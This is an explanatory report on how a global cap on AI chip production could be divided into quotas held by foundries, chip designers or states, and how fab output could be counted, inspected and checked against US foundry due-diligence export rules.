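# Who should hold AI chip production quotas: foundries, chip designers or states

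## What would an AI chip quota limit, and who could hold it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Some researchers who want to slow AI development have proposed that governments agree to cap the world's total output of these chips in a given period. Because a global cap doesn't bind any particular party, it has to be divided into quotas, each with a quota holder responsible for staying within it. The holders could be foundries, which fabricate chips to customers' designs (TSMC in Taiwan is by far the largest); chip designers, which order their chips from foundries (Nvidia owns no chip factories); or states, which would divide their quotas among firms.

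No government has set a quota on AI chip production, so any answer about who should hold one must be inferred from draft treaties, US export rules for chips, economic theory, and the record of quotas on other goods.

### One chip, from design to data center

The question of who could hold a quota arises because no single company makes an AI chip. For example, one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, sold as Ironwood, might end up running models for the AI company Anthropic.

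Google designs the chip with Broadcom, an American chip company that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calls its long-running partner on the TPU. TSMC then makes the processor on silicon discs called wafers, which it cuts into individual dies. For this TPU it uses its 3-nanometer process, one of its most advanced. Meanwhile, one of three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron) produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor die.

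TSMC also joins the parts, using an advanced packaging process it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC sets the processor die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging happens about 8 weeks before the chip ships. The processor die is made earlier, and Epoch AI has used both 12 and 16 weeks as the lag between its production and the chip's shipment.

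After testing, chips go into servers. Broadcom delivers Anthropic's TPUs already installed in complete server racks rather than as loose chips, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025). The racks then go to a data center.

Epoch AI notes that Google and Amazon leave their inventory of finished chips with their manufacturing partners, so an inspector looking for Google's unsold TPUs would have to visit Broadcom. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chip with help from Marvell and Alchip. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips under its own name and carries raw materials, half-built chips and finished chips on its own balance sheet.

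### Who makes how much

Fabrication is close to a monopoly. Epoch AI puts TSMC at about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication, a figure that also covers phone and PC chips. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher outside China, since Epoch AI's wafer counts for the four designers it follows most closely (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) are counts of TSMC wafers. A second foundry may be entering the market. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, cited reports that Samsung will manufacture a chip that Anthropic is helping to design.

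Design is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2026 Nvidia's chips accounted for over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. That share counts all chips sold so far, so it lags behind the current year's output, and in-house accelerators (chips that a cloud or AI company designs mainly for its own data centers) are growing fast. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.) More designers are also entering the market. Broadcom's chief executive told analysts that custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were ramping up (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating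 in Q4*), and OpenAI's first chip had begun to ship (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

China has a partly separate AI chip supply chain. In July 2026, Levi Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic designers had passed half of the Chinese market. The main ones are Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon. A worldwide cap would have to bind these designers and the fabs that serve them, so giving the quota to TSMC alone would not be enough.

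According to Epoch AI, the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and of its HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. A later Epoch AI estimate puts their packaging share at 80 to 85%. Advanced packaging and HBM are used almost exclusively for AI, while leading-edge fabs mostly make chips for other uses.

### What a production cap leaves alone

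A production cap limits only how many chips are made each year. Other rules can separately limit where the chips go, who owns them and what they run.

Export controls restrict which chips may cross which borders, but not how many a country may build for use at home. An ownership limit would restrict how much computing power one company may hold. By Epoch AI's count, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. A production cap could leave that share unchanged, or raise it if those firms outbid other buyers for scarce chips. Limits on use apply to chips that already exist. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.

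A production cap also does nothing about the chips already installed. The installed stock keeps rising until annual retirements match production. If the world makes Q chips a year and each lasts L years, the stock levels off at Q × L.

### What the proposals say

Even people who want strict controls rarely propose production caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, and lists production caps separately from export controls, chip tracking and reporting of compute use. Six of the eight proposals include tracking chip production, but only two include capping it, and neither makes clear who would hold the quotas.

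One of the two is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Article VI lets the treaty's Executive Council limit total annual production of AI chips. The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and it can act only by consensus, so either country could block a limit. The limit is meant to prevent "breakout", in which a country that had stockpiled chips, or the capacity to make them, could leave the treaty and race ahead before anyone stopped it.

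The paragraph sets a total but does not divide it or name anyone who must keep to a share. Some of the surrounding duties fall on states, which may not sell or transfer AI chips outside the treaty's tracking system. Another applies plant by plant, halting production at any facility that inspectors cannot track. Article VI could therefore be used to support either state-held or foundry-held quotas. The draft also mentions a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves impossible. A ban needs no quota holders, though inspectors would still have to check that fabs were making only other chips.

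The draft proposes a limit that would allow replacement of aging chips plus modest expansion, but it gives no number. Its tightness can be roughly estimated from recent growth. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, last year's output was 40% of this year's, and the year before's was 16%. Five years of production, including this year's, add up to about 1.65 times this year's output. If chips last five years, a cap that only replaced them would therefore average about a third of current output a year. If they last three years, it would be about half. The cap Scher and colleagues propose would thus cut production deeply at a time when buyers want far more, and every quota would be worth a lot of money.

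The other proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), is more specific. Countries or blocs would allocate quotas to "domestic manufacturers" under an international agreement. The paper gives the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples. National regulators would license "chipmakers" to produce above set thresholds, and chipmakers would log every wafer batch on a tamper-proof ledger.

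This looks like a quota that states hold and pass on to firms, but it is unclear which firms. People often call Nvidia a chipmaker, but it has no wafers of its own to log. The ledger duty makes sense only for a company that runs a fab, which suggests that the firms are foundries. If "domestic manufacturer" means the foundry, Taiwan's government would hand out the quota that covers most of Nvidia's chips, whereas the US government would do so if it means the designer. The two models that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite for their scheme also differ in who holds the quota. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets production quotas for companies that make controlled drugs, while the oil producers' group OPEC sets them for countries.

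### Three ways to assign the same chip

The Ironwood TPU shows how the assignments differ. The numbers below are invented, except for 8 million H100-equivalents a year, which is about how fast Broadcom was shipping TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

*Foundries hold the quotas.* The treaty's administrators limit the AI chips leaving TSMC's plants this year to a total of 30 million H100-equivalents, whoever ordered them. For each AI product, TSMC reports how many wafers it processed, how many good dies it cut and packaged, and which customer each batch was for. Google has no quota of its own. Its Ironwood chips count against TSMC's quota, and it competes with Nvidia and AMD for a share.

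*Chip designers hold the quotas.* The administrators allow Google a total of 8 million H100-equivalents in chips made to its designs, across all foundries. Google reports each design and its computing speed, all its foundry orders, and the number of finished chips that it or a partner such as Broadcom has received. TSMC has no limit of its own, but it may fill Google's orders only up to Google's limit. Someone must first decide whether Google or Broadcom counts as the designer of a TPU.

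*States hold the quotas.* The administrators tell the United States that its share is 20 million H100-equivalents. Washington divides that share among firms by license, auction or some other rule, and reports both the division and the firms' actual output. The treaty must first specify which state's quota a chip counts against. An Ironwood chip could count against the quota of Taiwan, where TSMC fabricates it, the United States, where Google designs it, or the country where it is installed in a data center.

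A state that holds a quota must still pass the limit down to foundries or designers, because it does not make chips itself. It therefore faces at home the same choice that the treaty avoided. The difference is that the state makes this choice and answers to the other treaty members when a firm exceeds its limit.

### What to count

The natural unit for a quota changes along the supply chain. A foundry counts wafers, then dies, and a packaging plant counts finished chips. The cap is meant to limit computing power, which these counts don't measure. Computing power is usually measured in total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. According to Epoch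 AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an Ironwood TPU is about 2.3 times as fast, which gives it a TPP of around 36,000. Google's 8 million H100-equivalents would come to about 127 billion TPP.

The units connect through a simple formula:

summed TPP = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × TPP per chip

Yield is the fraction of dies that work. If a wafer holds 60 large dies, 80% of them work and each chip needs one, the wafer gives 48 chips. If engineers raise the yield to 90%, it gives 54, which is an eighth more computing power from the same wafer. A quota counted in wafers would not limit that gain, and it would reward the holder for finding more gains like it.

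A quota on finished chips has a different weakness, which is that total computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. According to Josh You, Broadcom's TPU shipments grew about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their computing power doubled, so the average chip became about a fifth more powerful. Counting dies instead would be no better, because a designer can put several on one chip or make each one larger.

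Summed TPP closes these gaps, but it measures only the raw computing power listed on a chip's specification sheet. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A TPP cap would not have limited the additional growth. It would also give designers an incentive to improve whatever TPP leaves out, such as memory speed. Summed TPP is still probably the least bad of the four measures, since counting wafers, dies or chips misses both those improvements and growth in raw speed.

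Of the terms in the formula, TSMC knows the wafer numbers and the yield, and the designer knows what the chip can do. Outsiders know neither precisely. Epoch AI, for example, estimates die sizes and yields from public specifications and analysts' reports because neither TSMC nor the designers disclose them. A TPP quota on foundries would therefore require performance data from designers, and one on designers would require foundries to confirm the wafer numbers and yield.

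It also matters when chips are counted. A die that TSMC finishes in December may not ship until spring. With output growing 2.5 times a year, if governments based the first quotas on past production, counting at the wafer stage instead of at shipment 16 weeks later would raise a holder's baseline by about a third.

### Three tests

*Verifiability* is how well others can check the quota holder's count. Evidence the holder does not control is the strongest. Google's statement that it received 800,000 TPUs is more credible if TSMC's packaging records show the same number and TSMC had no reason to misstate it.

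*Incentive to evade* is what the holder would gain by secretly producing above the quota, weighed against the chance and consequences of being caught. A binding cap raises the price of a chip, and the resulting extra profit per chip is the scarcity rent. A company that keeps the rent gains more from each hidden chip than one that earns only a fabrication fee.

*Bargaining power* is what the holder can demand from customers, suppliers or governments that need part of its quota. The demands need not be about money. A foundry could favor one designer over another, and a state could trade chips for diplomatic support.

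A choice of quota holder can do well on one criterion and badly on another. If TSMC held a quota, inspectors could plausibly watch all of its advanced plants because there are so few, but that same concentration would let TSMC decide whether Google or Nvidia got the chips made under the quota.

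## How would a quota on foundries be counted and checked?

If TSMC held a quota, inspectors would have to track silicon through its plants, from blank wafers to finished chips, and compare what they found with TSMC's own figures. No treaty proposal describes that process in detail, so the sequence below is an inference from the ordinary steps of chipmaking and the kind of accounting nuclear inspectors use.

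### From wafer plan to closing balance

Before the year starts, TSMC declares a wafer plan. For each AI product, the plan lists the customer, the plant, the expected number of wafers processed, the expected yield and the computing speed of each die. TSMC gets the speed from the chip's designer and may not be able to check it alone.

TSMC logs each blank wafer that enters the production line as a wafer start. Each wafer has its own ID mark, travels through the fab in a box of up to 25, and takes months to finish. Technicians then test every die and record which ones work. The good dies go to an advanced packaging plant, where workers join them to memory, test the finished chips and give each one a serial number.

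At the end of the year, inspectors check that the numbers balance:

opening stock + good dies made = dies packaged + dies lost in packaging + closing stock

Suppose TSMC starts with no stock and makes 3.78 million good dies of one product. If the packaging plants turn 3.4 million of them into chips and ruin 80,000, then 300,000 should be in storage. If inspectors find only 200,000, then 100,000 dies are missing, which is enough for a large data center.

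Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way. States declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit regularly to measure it and check the accounts (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

The treaty would also have to specify which of these numbers counts against the quota. In the example, TSMC has used 3.78 million units of its quota if the treaty counts good dies, but 3.4 million if it counts packaged chips.

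### Wafers, yield and computing power

For a chip with a single processor die, computing power comes down to four numbers multiplied together: wafers, dies per wafer, yield and performance per die. The number of dies per wafer is mostly geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, engineers commonly use this approximation:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The left-hand term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The right-hand term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, where square dies don't fit a round wafer.

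Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 square millimeters, and the wafer is 300 millimeters across. The formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies per wafer. If 60% of them work (an assumed figure), 100,000 wafers produce 100,000 × 63 × 0.6 = 3.78 million good dies. At 15,824 TPP each, that is about 60 billion TPP.

If Nvidia designs a die of the same size that is twice as fast, a quota of 100,000 wafers would let TSMC make 3.78 million of the new dies, with a total computing power of about 120 billion TPP. That would double the world's supply of computing power from this product without breaking any rule. Under a quota of 60 billion TPP, TSMC would have to stop after 50,000 wafers.

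A TPP quota therefore depends on an accurate figure for performance per die. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that monitors could infer a chip's performance from its design or an independent teardown of a finished chip. Performance per die is probably the easiest of the four numbers to verify, because inspectors need to take apart only a few chips of each model.

Yield is much harder to check. Tehranipoor (2018), in *Hardware Metering*, a set of university lecture slides on hardware security, notes that the foundry decides or predicts the yield. If TSMC reported a yield of 55% when the true figure was 60%, it would leave 315,000 working dies off its books without making any extra wafers.

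The definition of a working die is also partly a commercial choice. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, so a die with a few broken blocks can still pass. If a designer tightens or loosens its standard, the yield changes without any cheating, and a dishonest foundry could use that as an excuse.

### Inspectors, cameras and audits

Several researchers have proposed inspecting fabs, though usually for purposes other than a production quota. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could visit fabs to determine how many chips they make and of what kind, and take samples midway through production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) grades the feasibility of dozens of such measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous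 AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades a shorter list and gives a maximum number of chips as an example of what fab inspections could check.

| Method | Use against a foundry | How feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits in fabs | Compare capacity and output with the declaration | High, under a year (Scher and Thiergart); medium (Barnett and colleagues) |
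| Satellite images | Find undeclared fabs under construction | High, under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Satellite images and electricity monitoring | Confirm that a fab has shut down | High (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors | Follow finished chips to their buyers | High (Barnett and colleagues) |
| Tracking raw materials and components | Compare purchases with declared output | Medium, one to three years (Scher and Thiergart) |

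Scher worked on both papers, but they grade fab inspections on scales that measure different things. For Scher and Thiergart, "high" means that they know of no major technological hurdle. They also assume political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they report low confidence in most of their grades. For Barnett and colleagues, "medium" means that implementing the measure would take significant effort. Together, the grades suggest that the necessary tools exist but that nobody has yet built an inspection system out of them.

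Barnett and colleagues also rate a complete shutdown as easier to verify than a fab's output. A fab that has stopped uses far less electricity, and other governments can see that from outside. But a fab that is 10% over its quota looks the same from outside as one within it, and a plant's electricity use doesn't show whether it is making AI chips or phone chips.

Counting production therefore requires access to the plant. Baker proposes three ways to detect a fab under-reporting its output. Instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply would record how much the machines process. Auditors would compare the fab's purchases of materials with its declared production. Guards at the exits would look for undeclared shipments.

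The exit checks have a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle leaving certain plants that was large enough to carry such a missile. Chips are far easier to hide. In the H100 example, one person can carry a box of 25 wafers containing about 945 good dies, so guards at a fab would have to search parcels and waste bins as well as trucks.

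To track chips after they leave the foundry, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, in which a register shows who is responsible for each chip at every stage. If a chip goes missing, the last registered holder is to blame, so each company has a reason to watch the next one. Random audits, from fabs to data centers, should be enough according to the paper, because anyone training a frontier model would need to divert a lot of chips.

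Companies can fake what inspectors see. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. That case concerned finished chips in data centers, but fabs could deceive inspectors too. Inspectors should therefore choose the samples themselves, at short notice, and use their own instruments.

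So far, proposals for production caps and proposals for fab inspections have mostly come from different people. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals. By their count, three include fab inspections and two include production caps, but none includes both. The two with caps do include some form of production tracking.

### Few plants, but shared production lines

The small number of plants is the best argument for putting the quota on foundries. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that most AI chips used TSMC's five-nanometer process, which they think only two or three plants run. Newer chips such as Google's Ironwood use the three-nanometer process, so the list of plants will change, but it should stay short.

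Inspecting 20 plants is well within what international agencies already do. By Baker's figures, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Weekly visits to 20 fabs would come to about 1,000 a year, and permanent teams would also be affordable. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve this concentration by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, so that there are fewer facilities to monitor if they ever agree on restraints.

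The cost of interrupting production could matter more than the number of visits. A full IAEA inventory at a large nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors one to two weeks, and the plant often has to shut down meanwhile. Fabs run day and night, so a shutdown would cut their output. Baker estimates that chip inspections would be affordable, but he assumes that inspectors could verify a fab's output without stopping production and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

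Another problem is that leading-edge fabs make AI chips on the same machines as the phone, PC and server chips that account for most of their output. Each chip design uses its own set of photomasks, the patterned plates that the machines use to print each layer of a circuit.

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone chips, for example by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory. This is true of finished chips, but the memory is added after the wafer leaves the fab, so inspectors there can examine only the die. Die size helps them tell AI chips from phone chips, since a wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimeters but only 63 the size of an H100, a difference visible at a glance. Size is much less useful for telling AI dies from large server processors and network chips. It can also mislead when an AI chip consists of many small dies. AMD's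 MI300X, for instance, has eight compute dies of roughly 115 square millimeters each, about the size of a phone chip.

The boundary of a plant can be hard to define. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, an overhead track carries wafers between two fabs belonging to SMIC, China's largest foundry. Inspectors who watched only one building could miss wafers that left through the other, so they would have to treat the two as one site.

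One way around the problem is to control what the machines can make. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests locking manufacturing equipment to an approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorize any change. The proposal is for a plant that makes a single kind of security processor. TSMC makes thousands of products, and requiring approval for every mask change would slow down the whole plant, including the lines unrelated to AI.

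Almost everything an inspector sees in an advanced packaging plant counts against the quota, whereas most of what a fab makes does not. A box of unexplained dies in a CoWoS plant is almost certainly for AI chips, but in a fab it could be for phones. It would therefore make sense to do the main count at packaging and check it against the fab's wafer records.

### Four ways to hide chips

A foundry that wanted to exceed its quota could understate its yield, as described above. To catch it, inspectors would need to examine the rejects. In the H100 example, a foundry that claims a 55% yield should have 2.84 million rejected dies. If it has secretly shipped the 315,000 good ones, the pile is 11% too small. If the good dies are still in the pile, waiting for someone to collect them, inspectors can find them by testing a random sample. Baker gives a formula for the size of the sample:

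sample size = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one hidden item, M is the number of hidden items and N is the total number in the pile. With 315,000 good dies among 2.84 million, inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one by testing 20. One working die wouldn't prove much, because testers make mistakes, but a few hundred tests would show whether good dies were far more common than honest errors could explain.

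This works only if the foundry has to keep its rejects until inspectors have sampled them and watched them being destroyed. Otherwise the foundry could claim it had already thrown them away. Baker suggests similar supervision for AI chips that their owners retire.

A foundry could also report its yield honestly but record some AI wafers as another product, such as server processors. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the pattern on the wafer with the masks on file for the declared product. Hiding 315,000 good H100 dies this way takes about 8,300 wafers. If the plant also processes 700,000 wafers of other products, a little over 1% of the wafers declared as non-AI products would be mislabeled. By the same formula, inspectors would have to examine about 200 wafers from different boxes for a 90% chance of finding a mislabeled one, ten times as many as with the rejects. They would also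 need someone who could recognize an AI chip from its pattern.

If the quota counts only packaged chips, a foundry might be able to get around it without lying, by making extra dies and storing them. A million good H100 dies fit on about 26,500 wafers, or 1,060 boxes, which would fit in one storeroom, where satellites couldn't see them. Because packaging comes so late in production, a country that left the treaty could start turning its stockpile into chips within a couple of months, as fast as its packaging plants allowed. The draft treaty's production limit is supposed to prevent this kind of breakout.

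Inspectors could find the stockpile by counting stored dies, because the closing stock would be too large for normal production. They could seal the boxes and check the seals on later visits, as the IAEA does with some 25,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. They would have to look beyond the foundry, since Nvidia carries half-built chips on its own books. A simpler solution is to count dies against the quota as soon as they pass their tests. A foundry would then gain no extra output by storing them, although the treaty would still need to limit the stock to, say, two months' supply.

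The hardest route to detect is probably packaging at an undeclared plant. Dies that left the fab falsely declared as scrap or server chips could go to a secret facility, and inspectors at the declared packaging plants would never see them. The best evidence would come from the memory makers. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 315,000 of them need nearly 1.6 million stacks. If the three big memory makers sold more stacks than the declared packaging plants had used, inspectors would know that someone was packaging chips elsewhere. Sales of specialized packaging equipment would be another clue.

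That check would weaken if other memory makers, for example in China, began to supply large amounts. It would also miss AI chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory, such as Groq's, which keep their data in memory on the processor die.

The history of nuclear inspections also suggests that undeclared sites deserve the most attention. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But the same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, most famously in Iraq. In most of the cases Baker reviewed, intelligence agencies tipped off the inspectors.

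Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Packaging plants would be easier to hide because they are smaller and cheaper, though TSMC's dominance of CoWoS packaging suggests that it is still difficult to do at scale.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country has limited money and skilled labor, so the more it puts into declared production, the less it has left for secret production. Inspectors could therefore estimate an upper bound on hidden output, even if they couldn't rule it out.

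### What foundries would have to reveal

Foundries would have good reasons to object to these checks. TSMC's lead over Samsung and Intel depends on process recipes that took years to develop, and a trained inspector might pick up parts of them by walking through the plant. Yield is also sensitive, since a customer that knew the true figure could use it to bargain for a lower price. The wafer plan would expose customers' secrets too, showing which chips Nvidia and Google planned to launch, and how many, before either company had announced them.

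Governments would also worry about Chinese inspectors at TSMC or American inspectors at SMIC. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may believe that the openness it needs to prove its compliance would make it less secure.

States have overcome such objections before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The negotiators were also under pressure to protect commercial secrets. But a location reveals much less than a production process does. Governments also gave up those secrets because they feared nuclear war, and few see AI as a comparable threat today.

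Inspectors could reduce the exposure of confidential information by measuring less. They can count the wafers that enter and leave a machine without knowing what the machine does to them, and guards at the exits don't need to enter the production area. For reviews of chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest small groups of experts from each country, working under strict information security.

Another approach is to limit who sees the data. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. The paper's main concern is tampering, such as adding a hidden flaw to a chip during production, and it concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Its proposals could be adapted to counting chips, which is a simpler task, but no one has tried them on a production quota.

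These remedies work fairly well for the recipes, because nobody needs a recipe to count wafers. They work less well for yield, because anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many good dies came out can calculate it. Inspectors could stay out of the fab and count only packaged chips, but then they couldn't detect an understated yield and could easily miss a stockpile of dies.

Under a workable treaty, foundries would therefore probably have to give their yield data to a neutral body that told member governments only whether each foundry's numbers balanced. Because it would hold the yields of TSMC, Samsung and SMIC, that body would be an obvious target for spies.

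## Can a foundry tell what it is making, and for whom?

To count its AI chips, TSMC has to know which of its products are AI chips. US export rules already make foundries responsible for working this out, and the rules apply to TSMC's plants in Taiwan because those plants use American technology. These rules are the closest thing to a test of a quota, though an imperfect one, because they restrict who may buy AI chips, not how many a foundry may make.

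### Two million dies

In 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules barred Huawei from buying the die. It reportedly matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei.

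The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, later alleged that TSMC had made large quantities of Ascend chips for Huawei's shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the center's estimate, which came from unnamed government officials, that TSMC made more than 2 million dies and Huawei now has all of them. If the dies were as large as an H100's and 60% of them worked, TSMC would have needed about 53,000 wafers to make 2 million good ones. Orders of that size go through a foundry's ordinary sales and planning departments and don't require smuggling.

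Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled Huawei's earlier Ascend 910, which TSMC had also made. The resemblance was a strong clue, and TSMC could probably have spotted it by comparing the new design with its records of the old one. But a foundry doesn't necessarily make such comparisons, and its contract with a customer may forbid it to analyze the design file.

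In other respects, Sophgo could pass as a normal customer. It designs AI chips for jobs such as video analysis, so an order for AI dies was not unusual. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* adds that the head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines, is said to have co-founded Sophgo. Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes, so it had a lot to lose by deceiving TSMC.

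A foundry that ships unpackaged dies also doesn't see how they are packaged, including how many go into one processor and whether someone adds high-bandwidth memory. In a 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China blamed Huawei's success on exports of unpackaged dies to designers outside China.

An outside laboratory identified the chip from a finished product, after TSMC had shipped the dies. Inspectors enforcing a quota could do this routinely by buying AI chips on the open market, taking them apart, working out which foundry made each die, and checking that the foundry had declared it.

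### The January 2025 rule

The US Commerce Department changed its rules about three months after the discovery. Since 2023, its Bureau of Industry and Security had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that this guidance failed because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the controlled level of performance. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into a more powerful product.

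The new rule reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic die made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled data-center chip. It can no longer accept the customer's word alone that the chip is something else. Unless someone it is allowed to rely on shows otherwise, the foundry must follow the export rules for controlled data-center chips, including any license requirement.

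The presumption does not apply if the US government trusts the designer. The rule began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Broadcom. Officials had reviewed each company's ownership, export-control compliance and history of buying advanced chips. An approved designer can supply an attestation, a formal statement of the chip's properties, and the foundry may rely on it.

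A designer that isn't on the list can still count as "authorized". It must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country that Washington treats as an export-control partner, and must not have a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to Washington. This status is temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for seeking full approval from April to December 31, 2026, after which applicants may stay authorized for 180 days.

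For any other designer, the outcome depends on the number of transistors in the finished chip. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can attest that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. If another company packages the chip, the attestation must come from one of 24 approved packaging and testing firms.

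Nobody has to count transistors under a microscope. For each die, the rule uses an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The foundry knows the density, which is the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If that is 100 million, an H100 die of 814 square millimeters counts as having about 81 billion transistors, far over the limit, and a phone chip of 100 square millimeters counts as having 10 billion. Each of the eight compute dies in AMD's MI300X has only 11.5 billion by this method, but together they have 92 billion, so the limit applies to the whole package and whoever assembled it has to provide the attestation.

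A fixed transistor limit covers more ordinary chips as manufacturing improves. On a process that fits 300 million transistors into a square millimeter, the same small phone chip would reach 30 billion transistors. That is probably why the limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory rises over time. A treaty that defined AI chips by transistor count would need similar updates.

The rule also requires foundries to file quarterly reports listing each authorized designer's name and address, the products that fall under the presumption, and the quantity sold. The foundry attaches a vetting form with questions about warning signs, such as a customer that seems to be overpaying or a freight company listed as the final destination. The bureau gave this job to foundries because only a few can make such chips, and they can help check a much larger number of designers and packagers.

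These reports resemble the production returns that a foundry quota would need, but foundries don't have to file them for approved designers, who include the most important customers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD). A quota would need the same kind of report for every customer, giving the chips' computing speed as well as their number.

### What changed in November 2026

The 2025 rule soon fell into doubt. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate Biden administration rule that would have required licenses for AI chip exports worldwide. According to the House committee chairman's letter, this left it unclear whether TSMC still had to make the checks before it shipped unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. The bureau settled the matter on November 19, 2026, with a new rule that kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome.

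Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concerns data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Its foundry provisions apply to designers that are neither approved nor authorized. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining options for such a designer depend on where it is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

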